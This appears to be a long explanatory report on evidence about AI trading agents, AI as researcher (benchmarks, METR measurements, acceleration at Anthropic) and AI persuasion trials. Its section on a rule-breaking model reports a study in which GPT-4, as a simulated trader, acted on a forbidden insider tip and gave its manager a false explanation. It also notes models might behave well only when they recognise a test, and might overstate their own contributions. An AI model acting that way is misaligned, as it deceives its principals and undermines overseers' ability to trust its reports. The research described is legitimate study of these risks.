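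A fund that loses everything one time in five is hardly sound, and a cautious person might well prefer the certain dollar. The Q-learning investors were wrong to withdraw only because their task was to earn as much as possible on average. When a defaulting fund still paid back 75 cents and the average return stayed the same, the point at which they stopped withdrawing fell by about 20 percentage points, and they no longer ran from funds above 0.77. In a variant where mass withdrawals could exhaust the fund's money, that point rose to about 0.95. Slower learning delayed the run but did not prevent it.

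The ECB's *Financial stability in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026), which summarizes the study, contrasts this "lose-lose" result with collusion, in which all the programs gain. But the programs make much the same learning mistake here as in the noisy market, giving up on a good choice after bad luck. The rules of the game determine whether this makes them richer or poorer.

The language models had a different problem. When the fund's strength was between 0.5 and 0.77, identical copies with identical instructions made different choices, because some expected the others to stay and some did not. It is surprising that the copies didn't act alike, since all 50 of Fayaz and colleagues' agents on Claude Opus 5.5 bought shares in TSMC. Perhaps the fund game has two equally defensible answers, and tiny differences in the computation decide between them.

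The copies agreed much better when each received its own slightly inaccurate estimate of the fund's strength. All of them then reasoned that investors should leave if their estimate was below some threshold, and withdrawals closely matched the theory. Some of their written reasoning identified the type of game from economics, so the agreement may depend on how closely the problem resembles a textbook one. Fewer of the models chose the equivalent of withdrawing when Anand and colleagues described the same game without mentioning a fund.

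### Will AI traders herd?

*Herding* means many traders do the same thing at once, which enlarges price swings. Hall (2024), an external member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, explains in the speech *Monsters in the deep?* why AI might increase it. Human traders differ partly because none can read everything. If firms settle on one best way to build a trading program, and every program can take in all the available data, investors will have little reason to put money into anything different. Hall called this an extended thought experiment and said he was not seeing it in markets. He also thought it possible that AI traders would be as diverse as people.

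According to Breeden, the Bank is working with international counterparts on simulations to find out when AI trading agents would herd and make a crisis worse. The work could also explore whether giving the agents different goals would prevent this. Her letter includes no results.

In the fund game, when all 30 Q-learning investors knew the fund's exact strength, a small change in it could switch them all from staying to leaving. When each had its own inaccurate estimate and the fund could not default, some left and others stayed. This early evidence suggests that differences in information can limit herding even among programs of identical design, which makes Hall's point about shared data more worrying than his point about shared design.

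### Do simple learners resemble real traders?

All of these markets are tiny, and Q-learning is far simpler than what a large trading firm could use. Dou and colleagues found that collusion persisted when the market maker also used Q-learning, and across a broad range of learning speeds. They also tested traders that learned at different speeds from one another and traders that adjusted their own learning speed. Collusion doesn't seem to be limited to Q-learning, as Anand and colleagues cite studies in which more complex learning programs, and language models that set prices for goods, also learned to collude.

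A more serious difficulty is that the simulations needed between 20 million and 50 billion rounds to settle down. At one round per second during US stock market hours, that would take between 3.4 and about 8,500 years. Dou and colleagues answer that hedge funds often train such programs in simulated markets before using them in real ones. But a fund that trains its program privately has to use imitations of its rivals, while the two programs in the experiment trained with the same rival they later faced. Restraint learned against an imitation might not last once the program trades against a competitor's program that learned something else.

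Real traders also don't know exactly what an asset is worth, and high profits in real markets attract newcomers. The simulations are good evidence that programs can learn to collude without anyone intending it, but these differences make them a poor guide to how often this happens or how much it costs. The paper was still under revision for the *American Economic Review* in July 2025, according to Dou and colleagues.

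### A model that broke the rules and hid it

The Q-learning programs were given no rule to break. In 2023, Jérémy Scheurer and colleagues tested whether a language model would break a rule when it had a reason to. They gave GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, a simulated job as a trader at an investment firm. They put it under pressure to improve its results and gave it a tip about a merger that was not yet public. The model had been told that trading on such a tip was forbidden. In many runs it traded anyway and then gave its manager a false explanation for the trade, although nobody had told it to do either.

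The GPT-4 experiment showed early on that a model could deceive the people it worked for without being told to. We can't tell from it how often a model would do this in a real job, because the researchers designed the situation to make rule-breaking tempting. GPT-4 is also far too old for the result to be much of a guide to the models of 2026. A newer model might follow the rule more reliably, or it might behave well only because it recognised the situation as a test. To distinguish between these, researchers would have to vary how realistic the job looks and how likely the model is to be caught, and compare the model's reports with its actual trades.

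## Evidence on AI as researcher

AI's research ability is easier to test than its trading ability, at least where a computer can check the result. A correct proof stays correct however many people read it, unlike a trading advantage, which shrinks once rivals copy it. Research ability also matters more to the argument about loss of control, since an AI that was good at AI research could help to improve itself.

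### Problems with known answers

FrontierMath, from the research organization Epoch AI, is a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems with definite answers that a program can check. When Epoch launched Tier 4, the hardest part, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro later solved 13%, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro solved 38%, according to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, rounds this to 98% and calls the test saturated, meaning it is now too easy to show which of the best models is better.

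The first and last scores come from different versions of the test. Digital Applied (2026) reports that Epoch corrected 135 FrontierMath problems and removed 12 in June 2026, and that scores rose while the ranking of models stayed much the same. This suggests that the old answer key had marked correct solutions as wrong. But even if half of the old key had been wrong, a model that scored 5% would have scored only about 10% with a correct key, so the correction explains a small part of the rise.

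OpenAI also paid for FrontierMath and had access to 28 of the 48 Tier 4 problems, with their solutions. If this access had helped its models, they should have done better on those 28. GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25% of them and 55% of the 20 that Epoch withheld, so there is no sign of an unfair advantage, although the numbers are small. Astra's score means it failed at most about one problem, so it must have solved nearly all of the 20 that OpenAI had never seen.

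### Open problems on a fixed budget

Epoch's newer test uses problems that nobody had solved, so unlike problems with known answers, they had not been shown to be solvable. Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician who died in 1996, posed many hundreds of problems. Thomas Bloom, who catalogues them, picked 68 that he considered both important and difficult. All 68 were unsolved in August 2026.

Under the rules in Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), a model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing and 72 hours of working time. It has no internet access, but it can search an offline library of mathematics papers. It must prove or disprove the statement in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof.

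Astra, which had almost completed Tier 4, solved only 2 of the 68 problems here, or 3%. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 solved none.

The spending limit partly explains this. Astra solved three more problems when Epoch gave it further attempts with larger budgets, but each solution cost between $363 and $1,384, above the $300 limit. More money didn't help with most of the list. Epoch's 172 attempts at other problems all failed, and the whole effort cost more than $220,000. Luck seems to matter less than the choice of problem, because Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at the two problems it solved in its official run.

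Requiring proofs in Lean also makes the test harder. An OpenAI model had earlier settled Erdős's unit distance conjecture with an 18-page proof in ordinary mathematical language. The Lean version was 1.2 million lines long, mainly because the proof relied on a deep theorem that nobody had yet written in Lean. A model could find the right idea for one of the 68 problems and still run out of money while formalizing it, so the 3% probably understates Astra's mathematical ability.

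### Time horizons

The best-known measure of AI's ability to do long pieces of work comes from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled people to attempt tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and computer security, and records how long they take when they succeed. Each model then attempts each task six times. METR fits a curve to the results, which can be written as:

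chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^b)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% time horizon, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. METR's data give Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, a 50% horizon of about 12 hours and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. These figures imply a b of about 0.6, a curve so shallow that tasks have to be ten times shorter for the model's success rate to rise from 50% to 80%. On the same curve, it would still fail about 6% of tasks that take a person seven minutes.

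METR (2026) estimated in January that the 50% horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every 89 days since 2024. The estimates depend considerably on which tasks are in the test. When METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and revised some of the old ones, its estimate of GPT-5's horizon rose from 138 minutes to 214, while its estimate for an early version of GPT-4 fell by more than half.

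The longest estimates are the least reliable, because METR can locate a model's horizon only if the model fails enough of the test's tasks. The enlarged task set had 31 tasks of eight hours or more. METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated how long the others would take. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 95% interval ran from about 5 hours to more than 60. Understanding AI reports that David Rein of METR stressed on Twitter how noisy this estimate was. Since May 2026, METR has warned that estimates above 16 hours are unreliable with that task set.

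Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published METR's next round of results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. The new tests include much longer tasks. According to Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete some tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of the tasks they can complete is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

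METR also added tasks that need judgement, and the models did much worse on them. When asked to design new tests of AI, the models produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, as Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports.

Witkin had already objected in *Against the METR graph* that the older tasks were too artificial to reveal much about real work. A program scored all of them, none involved other agents, and mistakes had consequences in only a few. He also thought METR's sample of people was too small and too close to its own circle. METR concedes several of these points. It compares its human testers to new hires or freelancers who don't know the project, so someone who knows it might finish much sooner. METR (2026) adds that people usually do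 months-long work in teams, while its tasks are self-contained, so it is unclear what a horizon of several months would mean.

These objections make a model's time horizon weaker evidence that it can do a job. They cast less doubt on the trend, since a model that completes longer tasks of the same artificial kind has still improved at those tasks.

### New results and the people who judged them

One way to avoid relying on artificial tasks is to ask the people who know a problem best. The mathematician Will Brian published a conjecture with Paul Larson in 2019 and tried several times to prove it without success. After AI solved it, he planned to write up the solution for publication, possibly with further work based on the AI's ideas, according to Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath*. He had rated the problem "moderately interesting" and expected a solution to merit a paper in a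 standard specialist journal. By July 2026, Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* described the unit distance result as proof that AI can make highly significant contributions to mathematics.

In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with Lean proofs, and warned that results without such proofs could contain errors. Part of the release can be judged against a good outside benchmark, because it solved many of Epoch's 68 Erdős problems at once. Bloom had chosen these before anybody knew the answers, and had picked only problems whose solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 had been solved, counting solutions from all sources, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

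That is a quarter of the list, less than two months after Epoch reported Astra's 3%. But the two figures measure different things, because OpenAI did not have to work within Epoch's limits, and finished proofs do not show how many attempts failed or what they cost. A Lean check confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. Mathematicians still have to decide whether the statement captures the original problem and whether the proof contains a useful idea.

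The same model produced OpenAI's September claim about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. The Erdős solutions make it more believable that the model can do original mathematics, but verifying this claim requires a separate check of the Navier–Stokes proof, by specialists or in Lean.

Outside mathematics, it is harder to say who discovered what. Anthropic announced in September 2026 that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system. A group in Copenhagen then said it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude, The New York Times reported. If the group is right, Claude started with much of the answer, like a trading model tested on a year that was in its training data. Claude may still have contributed, but outsiders can't judge how much without the full record of what it was told.

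In AI research itself, outside judges have been less impressed. Kirgis and colleagues, in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), gave agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did the engineering, but the original authors rejected both of the agents' papers. Two cases are very few, and people who have spent months on a question may be hard to please when somebody else answers it. Still, the agents could carry out the work but did not produce research that specialists wanted, which resembles what METR saw when models tried to design tests.

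METR ran a cheaper and more measurable version of the same comparison on a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two. METR estimated that each further 1% improvement took roughly 16 hours of human work, which would cost about $2,500 at $150 an hour. It gave six models up to $10,000 per run to improve on a recent record. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5%, while the apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

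The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best model was cheaper than people only for budgets up to about $3,300. The contest's maintainer thought he could in principle use about 70% of the models' ideas but found few of them very original. METR considers the human cost very uncertain, and neither of the two successful models is the strongest of 2026. But this test is closer to real AI research than a mathematics benchmark, because the models started from a method that people had already improved dozens of times.

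### What the companies report about themselves

AI companies see far more of their models' research than outsiders do, and some publish figures on it. Anthropic estimates that the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads" under human supervision rose from below 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. Anthropic used its own models to rate the work, so a model that overstates its part in a project would inflate the figure. If the company also switched to a newer model for the ratings, that change could account for some of the rise. Someone outside Anthropic could check the ratings by scoring a sample of the same projects without seeing Claude's scores.

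OpenAI said in September that it had built an "automated research intern", by which it means a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled person a few days. OpenAI wrote this definition and decided that its system met it. People still direct the system and set the research priorities. According to Help Net Security, more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks OpenAI's agents completed still needed human intervention.

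OpenAI has also published success rates for internal tasks of different lengths, and Google has released a similar chart. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam calculates from them that models succeed 80% of the time on tasks of only about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The OpenAI figure includes his upward adjustment for vague requests and faulty tools. Projecting benchmark scores onto METR's scale gives horizons 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure.

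Some of that gap arises because METR times people who are new to a task. An expert inside a company might be up to ten times faster, so the same task counts as shorter there. Adjusting for this would still leave a gap of three or four times. Researchers may also hand over work they expect to be difficult, or stop an agent that a benchmark would have allowed to continue. Naam's figures are therefore a better guide to how much a researcher can safely delegate today than to the hardest task a model can do.

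Staff estimates are much higher. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls, Anthropic employees with access to the company's best internal model said on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered the polls very weak evidence because people put little effort into their answers and individual gains differ from company-wide gains, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports. In May, METR (2026) had similarly criticized a survey in Anthropic's February risk report because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and earlier METR research had found that people are bad at judging their own speed-up.

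Counting code avoids relying on opinions, but it can overstate how much research has sped up. Anthropic reported that contributors added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa, a METR researcher whose colleagues do not all agree with him, examined what this implies about research. If coding takes half of a researcher's time and every experiment needs a fixed amount of code, making coding instant would let the researcher run twice as many experiments and produce twice as much code. For instant coding to increase code eightfold, with the same amount of code per experiment, coding must previously have taken seven-eighths of the researcher's time. More likely, researchers now write code they would previously have done without, or AI writes longer code for the same job.

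### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

In 2026 Anthropic let METR staff spend 11 weeks, until 29 October, examining its research by interviewing about 15 employees and reviewing internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores, including those of three unreleased models. Since October 2025, the index has grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. After considering other evidence, METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

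This goes further than Anthropic's public statements. Its August risk report said that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less certain and called it plausible that the company had passed that factor. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. The exact number matters mainly because Anthropic has attached safety commitments to a doubling.

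| Figure | Who judged it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 12 times | Anthropic staff, in polls | How much more productive they think they are |
| 8 times | Anthropic, by counting | Code added per day |
| 26% | Anthropic's models | Share of AI research that Claude leads |
| Below 2 times | Anthropic, in public | Speed of research, August 2026 |
| 1.9 times | METR | Growth of Anthropic's benchmark index |
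| 1.4 times | METR | Growth of the index with all developers' models |

The last row is the main reason to doubt a doubling. METR suggests the figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Naam thinks much of Anthropic's acceleration came from catching up with its rivals. The period METR used for comparison may also have been unusually slow, and the index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI improves fastest.

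METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't settle this. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. That may be a good reason, but readers still have to trust METR's judgement, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR's team disagreed on some points.

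METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, AI alone makes Anthropic's progress roughly 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, whose work Naam describes, find that increased spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration. They do not settle how much AI contributed.

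The 26% of the work that Claude leads cannot by itself explain the speed-up. If Claude did that share instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. Anthropic staff told METR that AI mostly helps researchers with their own work and does little of it alone. If so, most of the gain would come from the 74% of the work that Claude does not lead.

### The feedback loop

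If AI speeds up AI research, each new model does more of the work and the next one arrives sooner. Rodriguez points out in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that each round also leaves less time to check whether a new model is safe before it helps build its successor. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the current name for the process behind Good's intelligence explosion.

A speed-up does not by itself create an explosion, because the gains from later rounds may shrink. The pace keeps rising only if each new model speeds up research by more than the next improvement gets harder to find. Suppose the first improvement takes 12 months without AI. Later ones might be equally hard, or each might need 30% more work than the last.

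| Improvement | Speed-up from AI | Months, equally hard | Months, each 30% harder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 12 | 12 |
| 2 | 1.5 times | 8 | 10.4 |
| 3 | 2 times | 6 | 10.1 |
| 4 | 2.5 times | 4.8 | 10.5 |

In the last column, AI more than doubles the speed of research, but new models soon stop arriving any faster. Cunningham and colleagues estimated in September 2026 that the real loop does not yet sustain itself. METR's later finding is compatible with this estimate because it measures Anthropic's current speed. A reader who saw only the second and third rows of the table would know that AI had sped up research, but could easily mistake one column for the other without knowing how hard the problems were.

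METR saw no sign of a bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data that would stop progress over the next 12 months. But it changed its mind about bottlenecks several times while doing the work and is not confident in this conclusion, according to Infobae. The blogger Zvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a naive extrapolation puts full self-improvement less than a year away. He notes that METR's staff had not expected to find such a large acceleration, which is a reason to take the result seriously. But the extrapolation depends on about a year of benchmark scores from one company.

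The benchmarks, the outside judges' assessments and the companies' own data show fairly consistently that AI does best when somebody has defined the task and a computer can check the result. They differ on how much this speeds up research as a whole, which depends partly on work the benchmarks barely cover, such as choosing which experiments to run. METR's test-design task is a small example of such work. If a model began to produce tests that METR's staff wanted to use, that would be better evidence of a self-sustaining loop than another rise in its mathematics scores.

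## Persuasion experiments with the public

Persuasion has no answer key for a computer to check, unlike a mathematics benchmark, but researchers can measure it well in randomized trials.

### How a persuasion trial works

In a typical trial, a participant reads a statement about a policy and rates their agreement with it from 0 to 100. Software then randomly assigns the participant to a persuader (a person or an AI) or to a control chat about something unrelated. The participant exchanges typed messages for several minutes and then rates the statement again. Researchers adjust for the first rating when they calculate the persuasive effect.

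If both groups start at 50, and the group that talks with a persuader ends at 64 while the group in the control chat ends at 52, the effect is 12 points, not 14, because people who heard no argument also moved by 2.

An effect on this scale is the average change in people's ratings, not the percentage of people who changed their minds. An effect of 12 points could mean that everybody moved by 12, or that a fifth of the group moved by 60 and the rest stayed where they were. The number of people who change sides also depends on where they began. If everybody moves up by 12 points, about 12% of people cross the midpoint when ratings start evenly spread from 0 to 100, but almost nobody does when nearly all ratings start close to 0 or 100.

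Many of these trials are *preregistered*, which means the researchers publish their methods and planned analysis before they collect data. This stops them from trying several analyses and reporting the most favorable one.

### From written messages to live conversation

Older AI systems were no better than people at persuasion. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* describes a review by Huang and Wang of 121 randomized experiments with 53,977 participants. The review found that AI and human communicators did not differ in their effect on attitudes or behaviour, and that AI was worse at changing people's intentions.

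*LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (Bai, Voelkel and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with 4,829 people. Messages written by large language models shifted opinions even on polarized topics such as a ban on assault weapons. *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found that GPT-4 was more likely than human debaters to increase an opponent's agreement.

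People in such studies usually have little to gain from persuading anyone or from being right. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), however, Liu, Salvi and colleagues paid quiz takers for correct answers to ten two-option questions. (Other researchers often cite this study under the name of Philipp Schoenegger, one of its lead authors.) For each question, the researchers gave the persuader one answer to argue for, sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Human persuaders earned a bonus when the quiz taker chose that answer.

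Quiz takers who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. When a persuader argued for the correct answer, they got 82% right if the persuader was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 78% if it was a person. When the persuader argued for the wrong answer, they got 55% right with Claude and 62% with a person. A second model, DeepSeek v3, was not significantly more persuasive than people overall, but it was better at misleading quiz takers.

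Claude's lead over the human persuaders started at about 13 percentage points and fell by about one point with each quiz question, while the humans stayed equally persuasive throughout. The decline came mostly from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer. Quiz takers who had stayed confident of the right answer despite Claude's arguments followed its advice less often afterwards. They may have been more stubborn, but the same experience with a human persuader had no such effect. It seems that people can learn to distrust a model after they catch it being wrong.

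Every wrong answer cost the quiz taker money, so the trial is relevant to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. It does not refute the prediction, because the human persuaders had a reason to try hard but no training, and the quiz takers didn't know they were accepting a loss.

*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) reports trials with real candidates around the 2024 US presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, plus one trial on a Massachusetts ballot measure about psychedelic drugs. According to Fabio Giglietto's summary, conversations of three to five rounds changed people's preferences much more than political advertising usually does.

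None of these trials compared AI with the best human persuaders. *This House Debates AI* (Belluzzo, Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026) came closer. It entered Llama 3.1 405B, an openly available model from Meta, in 100 formal debates against 20 experienced debaters. The model won 51.2% of them and ranked sixth out of 21. But the raters judged who had debated better, which is not quite the same as judging who had changed their minds.

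### What makes a model persuasive

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, published in *Science*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments large enough to compare methods of persuasion. The experiments covered 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues.

GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word message, and GPT-4.5 was 52% more persuasive. *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2025), an earlier and smaller study, found no clear advantage for interactive messages.

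The instructions mattered too. Models had an effect of 8.3 points when told only to be as persuasive as they could, and 10.6 when told to rely on facts and evidence. Some techniques from psychology did worse than the plain instruction to be persuasive, including moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own moral values.

Larger models were only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that using ten times as much computing power in training would add 1.6 points. Two versions of GPT-4o, presumably of equal size, differed by 3.5 points because OpenAI had trained them differently after the initial stage. The team also trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, and sent that one. This raised the effect of a small Llama model from about 6 points to about 9, matching the older and less persuasive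 version of GPT-4o. Such a model can run on a laptop, so a company cannot prevent others from building persuasive models by restricting its own best ones.

### Personal targeting

Many people expected AI to be persuasive because it could tailor its message to each listener. Salvi and colleagues point out that profiling each person and writing a message to match has taken campaigns a lot of work, and that a language model could remove most of it.

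Targeting messages to individuals seems to make them only slightly more persuasive. Argyle and colleagues found that targeted messages were not clearly more persuasive than a generic one. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three methods of targeting, including giving the model a person's initial opinion and the reasons for it, and training models on data that included age, ideology and party. Targeting added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point.

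One possible explanation is that a person arguing with a chatbot reveals most of the information it can use anyway. These trials also used only a short questionnaire, and did not test what a model could do with years of somebody's private messages or with the trust of a person who talks to it every day.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI Systems Out-Persuade Expert Humans* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding comparison of AI with human persuaders. The paper, which appeared in June 2026 and was revised in November, reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 *persuadees*, the people whose opinions or actions the persuaders tried to change. Several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body.

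The first three experiments covered ten British policy questions. The people being persuaded typed messages to a partner for a median of 14 minutes, without knowing whether their partner was a person or an AI. The AI persuaders were six models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all instructed to rely on information. The control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.

The human persuaders ranged from ordinary members of the public to professional persuaders. The team first ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants to find talented amateurs, and invited roughly the top tenth. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The debaters also chose the ten policy questions. Every group except the random members of the public competed for a top prize of £1,000.

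| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Effect (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 | About 13 conversations in the tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | Three weeks' notice, about 8 hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | A week's notice, about 10,000 conversations in their careers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

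AI shifted opinions by about 13 points, roughly one and a half times as much as the debaters did. Canvassers, who approach strangers on behalf of a cause, did slightly worse than the tournament winners. AI led on all ten questions. Its lead was 8.7 points among people who initially agreed with the policy less than most others did, and 3.7 points among those who agreed more, perhaps partly because people who already agree have less room to increase their agreement.

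An average can hide one brilliant individual, so the team estimated a separate effect for each persuader. The best was 9.9 points, still 4 points below AI. Most persuaders had 20 or fewer conversations, and the method pulls such uncertain estimates towards the group's average, so it could understate a rare talent. Without this correction, three of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if all the humans had been exactly as good as AI.

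The team then tried to help the debaters catch up. Forty-three of them returned and spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool. They could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see how far each of their earlier conversations had moved the other person. For any moment in those conversations, the tool also showed what the AI would have written.

Afterwards they wrote messages that were 19% longer and made 54% more checkable claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only 1.0 point (95% interval −0.5 to 2.5), so the coaching may not have helped. AI led by 4.1 points in this experiment and by 6.0 in the first. The 6.0 is higher than the 4.6 in the table because the table averages AI's results over three experiments.

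### A pound for charity

People can move a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment measured donations of real money. Persuadees had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. They first talked with Claude Opus 4.6, with one of 18 canvassers, or with a model that discussed something unrelated. The canvassers came from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity between 2016 and 2023.

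The canvassers raised donations by 6.6 pennies per person compared with the control group. Claude raised them by 21.3 pennies, a lead of 14.7 with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1. People who talked to Claude were 6 percentage points more likely to give anything, and those who gave also gave more. Clark reported in *Import AI 462* that the lead was 10.8 pennies in the June version of the paper.

On the revised figures, Claude's effect was about three times the canvassers'. That ratio is much less certain than the difference in pence, because the canvassers' true effect could be anywhere from 1.5 to 11.6 points.

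Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that people may behave quite differently when giving away more than a fraction of a pound. The money was also a bonus that the people being persuaded had only just received. Although giving it up is a loss, many people are glad to give to children in need, so the trial is only weak evidence that AI can talk people into acting against their interests. It does show that the lead extended beyond what people say about their opinions.

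### Length, speed and the number of claims

The unrestricted models averaged 294 words per reply and answered in less than a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. To find out how much this mattered, Hackenburg and colleagues held some of the AI persuaders to roughly the debaters' length and speed. AI's lead over the coached debaters then disappeared, with a difference of 0.0 points (interval −1.7 to 1.6).

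When the models wrote at human length and speed, they were about as persuasive as very good debaters who had received extra coaching. Their "superhuman persuasion" did not seem to come from a better way of arguing. A team of people writing together for one side might close part of the gap, and so might a debater with a file of prepared answers, though the chat software did not allow pasting.

The proposed explanation is the number of checkable claims, such as a statistic or the result of a policy in another country. Unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted version made about 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasive effect. After adjusting for the number of claims, the team found no clear difference between AI and humans. The people being persuaded also rated the restricted AI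 about 12 points lower for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned, but only 6 or 7 points lower for how enjoyable it was and how well it understood them.

The 2025 experiments support the same conclusion. The instruction to use facts increased both the number of claims and the persuasive effect, and each additional claim was associated with a 0.3-point larger effect.

This is strong evidence that length and speed caused AI's lead, because the software randomly assigned people to the restricted or the unrestricted version. It is weaker evidence that the number of claims did. The restriction reduced the number of words and claims and lengthened the wait for each reply, and any of these changes could have made the AI less persuasive. The number of claims was not randomly assigned, and it might partly be a result of persuasion, because someone who is starting to agree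 may keep talking longer, giving the persuader time to make more claims.

Hackenburg and colleagues found that the number of claims predicted the effect better than the number of words did, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. A direct test would vary only the number of claims, holding length and speed constant. Even then, it might still be unclear why more claims persuade better. Each claim may add a little, a longer list may be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people may take a long list as a sign of a good case.

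Debaters in the coaching trial made 54% more claims and hardly improved, but the trial was too small to distinguish the expected gain from none. The restricted AI lost 4.2 points when its claims fell by two-thirds. If equal proportional changes in the number of claims have equal effects, 54% more claims would add about 1.6 points, which is well within the interval for the debaters' gain.

Liu and colleagues instead attribute their result to Claude sounding more certain. It used more words such as "completely" and "totally", and persuaders who used more of them were more successful. But in the 2026 experiments, the AI persuaders used fewer such words than the humans and still won. Confidence might matter more in a short quiz, where the listener mainly has to decide whether to trust an answer, than in a long argument about policy.

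### Persuasion and accuracy

If models persuade people through the quantity of facts, a model instructed to produce many may run out of accurate ones. In the 2025 experiments, fact-checkers (mostly an AI, which the team tested against professionals) rated 81% of all claims accurate. But when the more persuasive version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions had an estimated effect of 15.9 points, and about 30% of its claims were inaccurate.

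The models' persuasiveness does not seem to come from their false claims. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. "It's not like lies are more compelling than truth," David Rand, one of the researchers, told Science News in *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. The trade-off between persuasiveness and accuracy isn't inevitable. Training a model to imitate successful conversations made it more accurate without making it less persuasive. In 2026, some of the AI persuaders were more accurate on average than the humans, though others were far less accurate.

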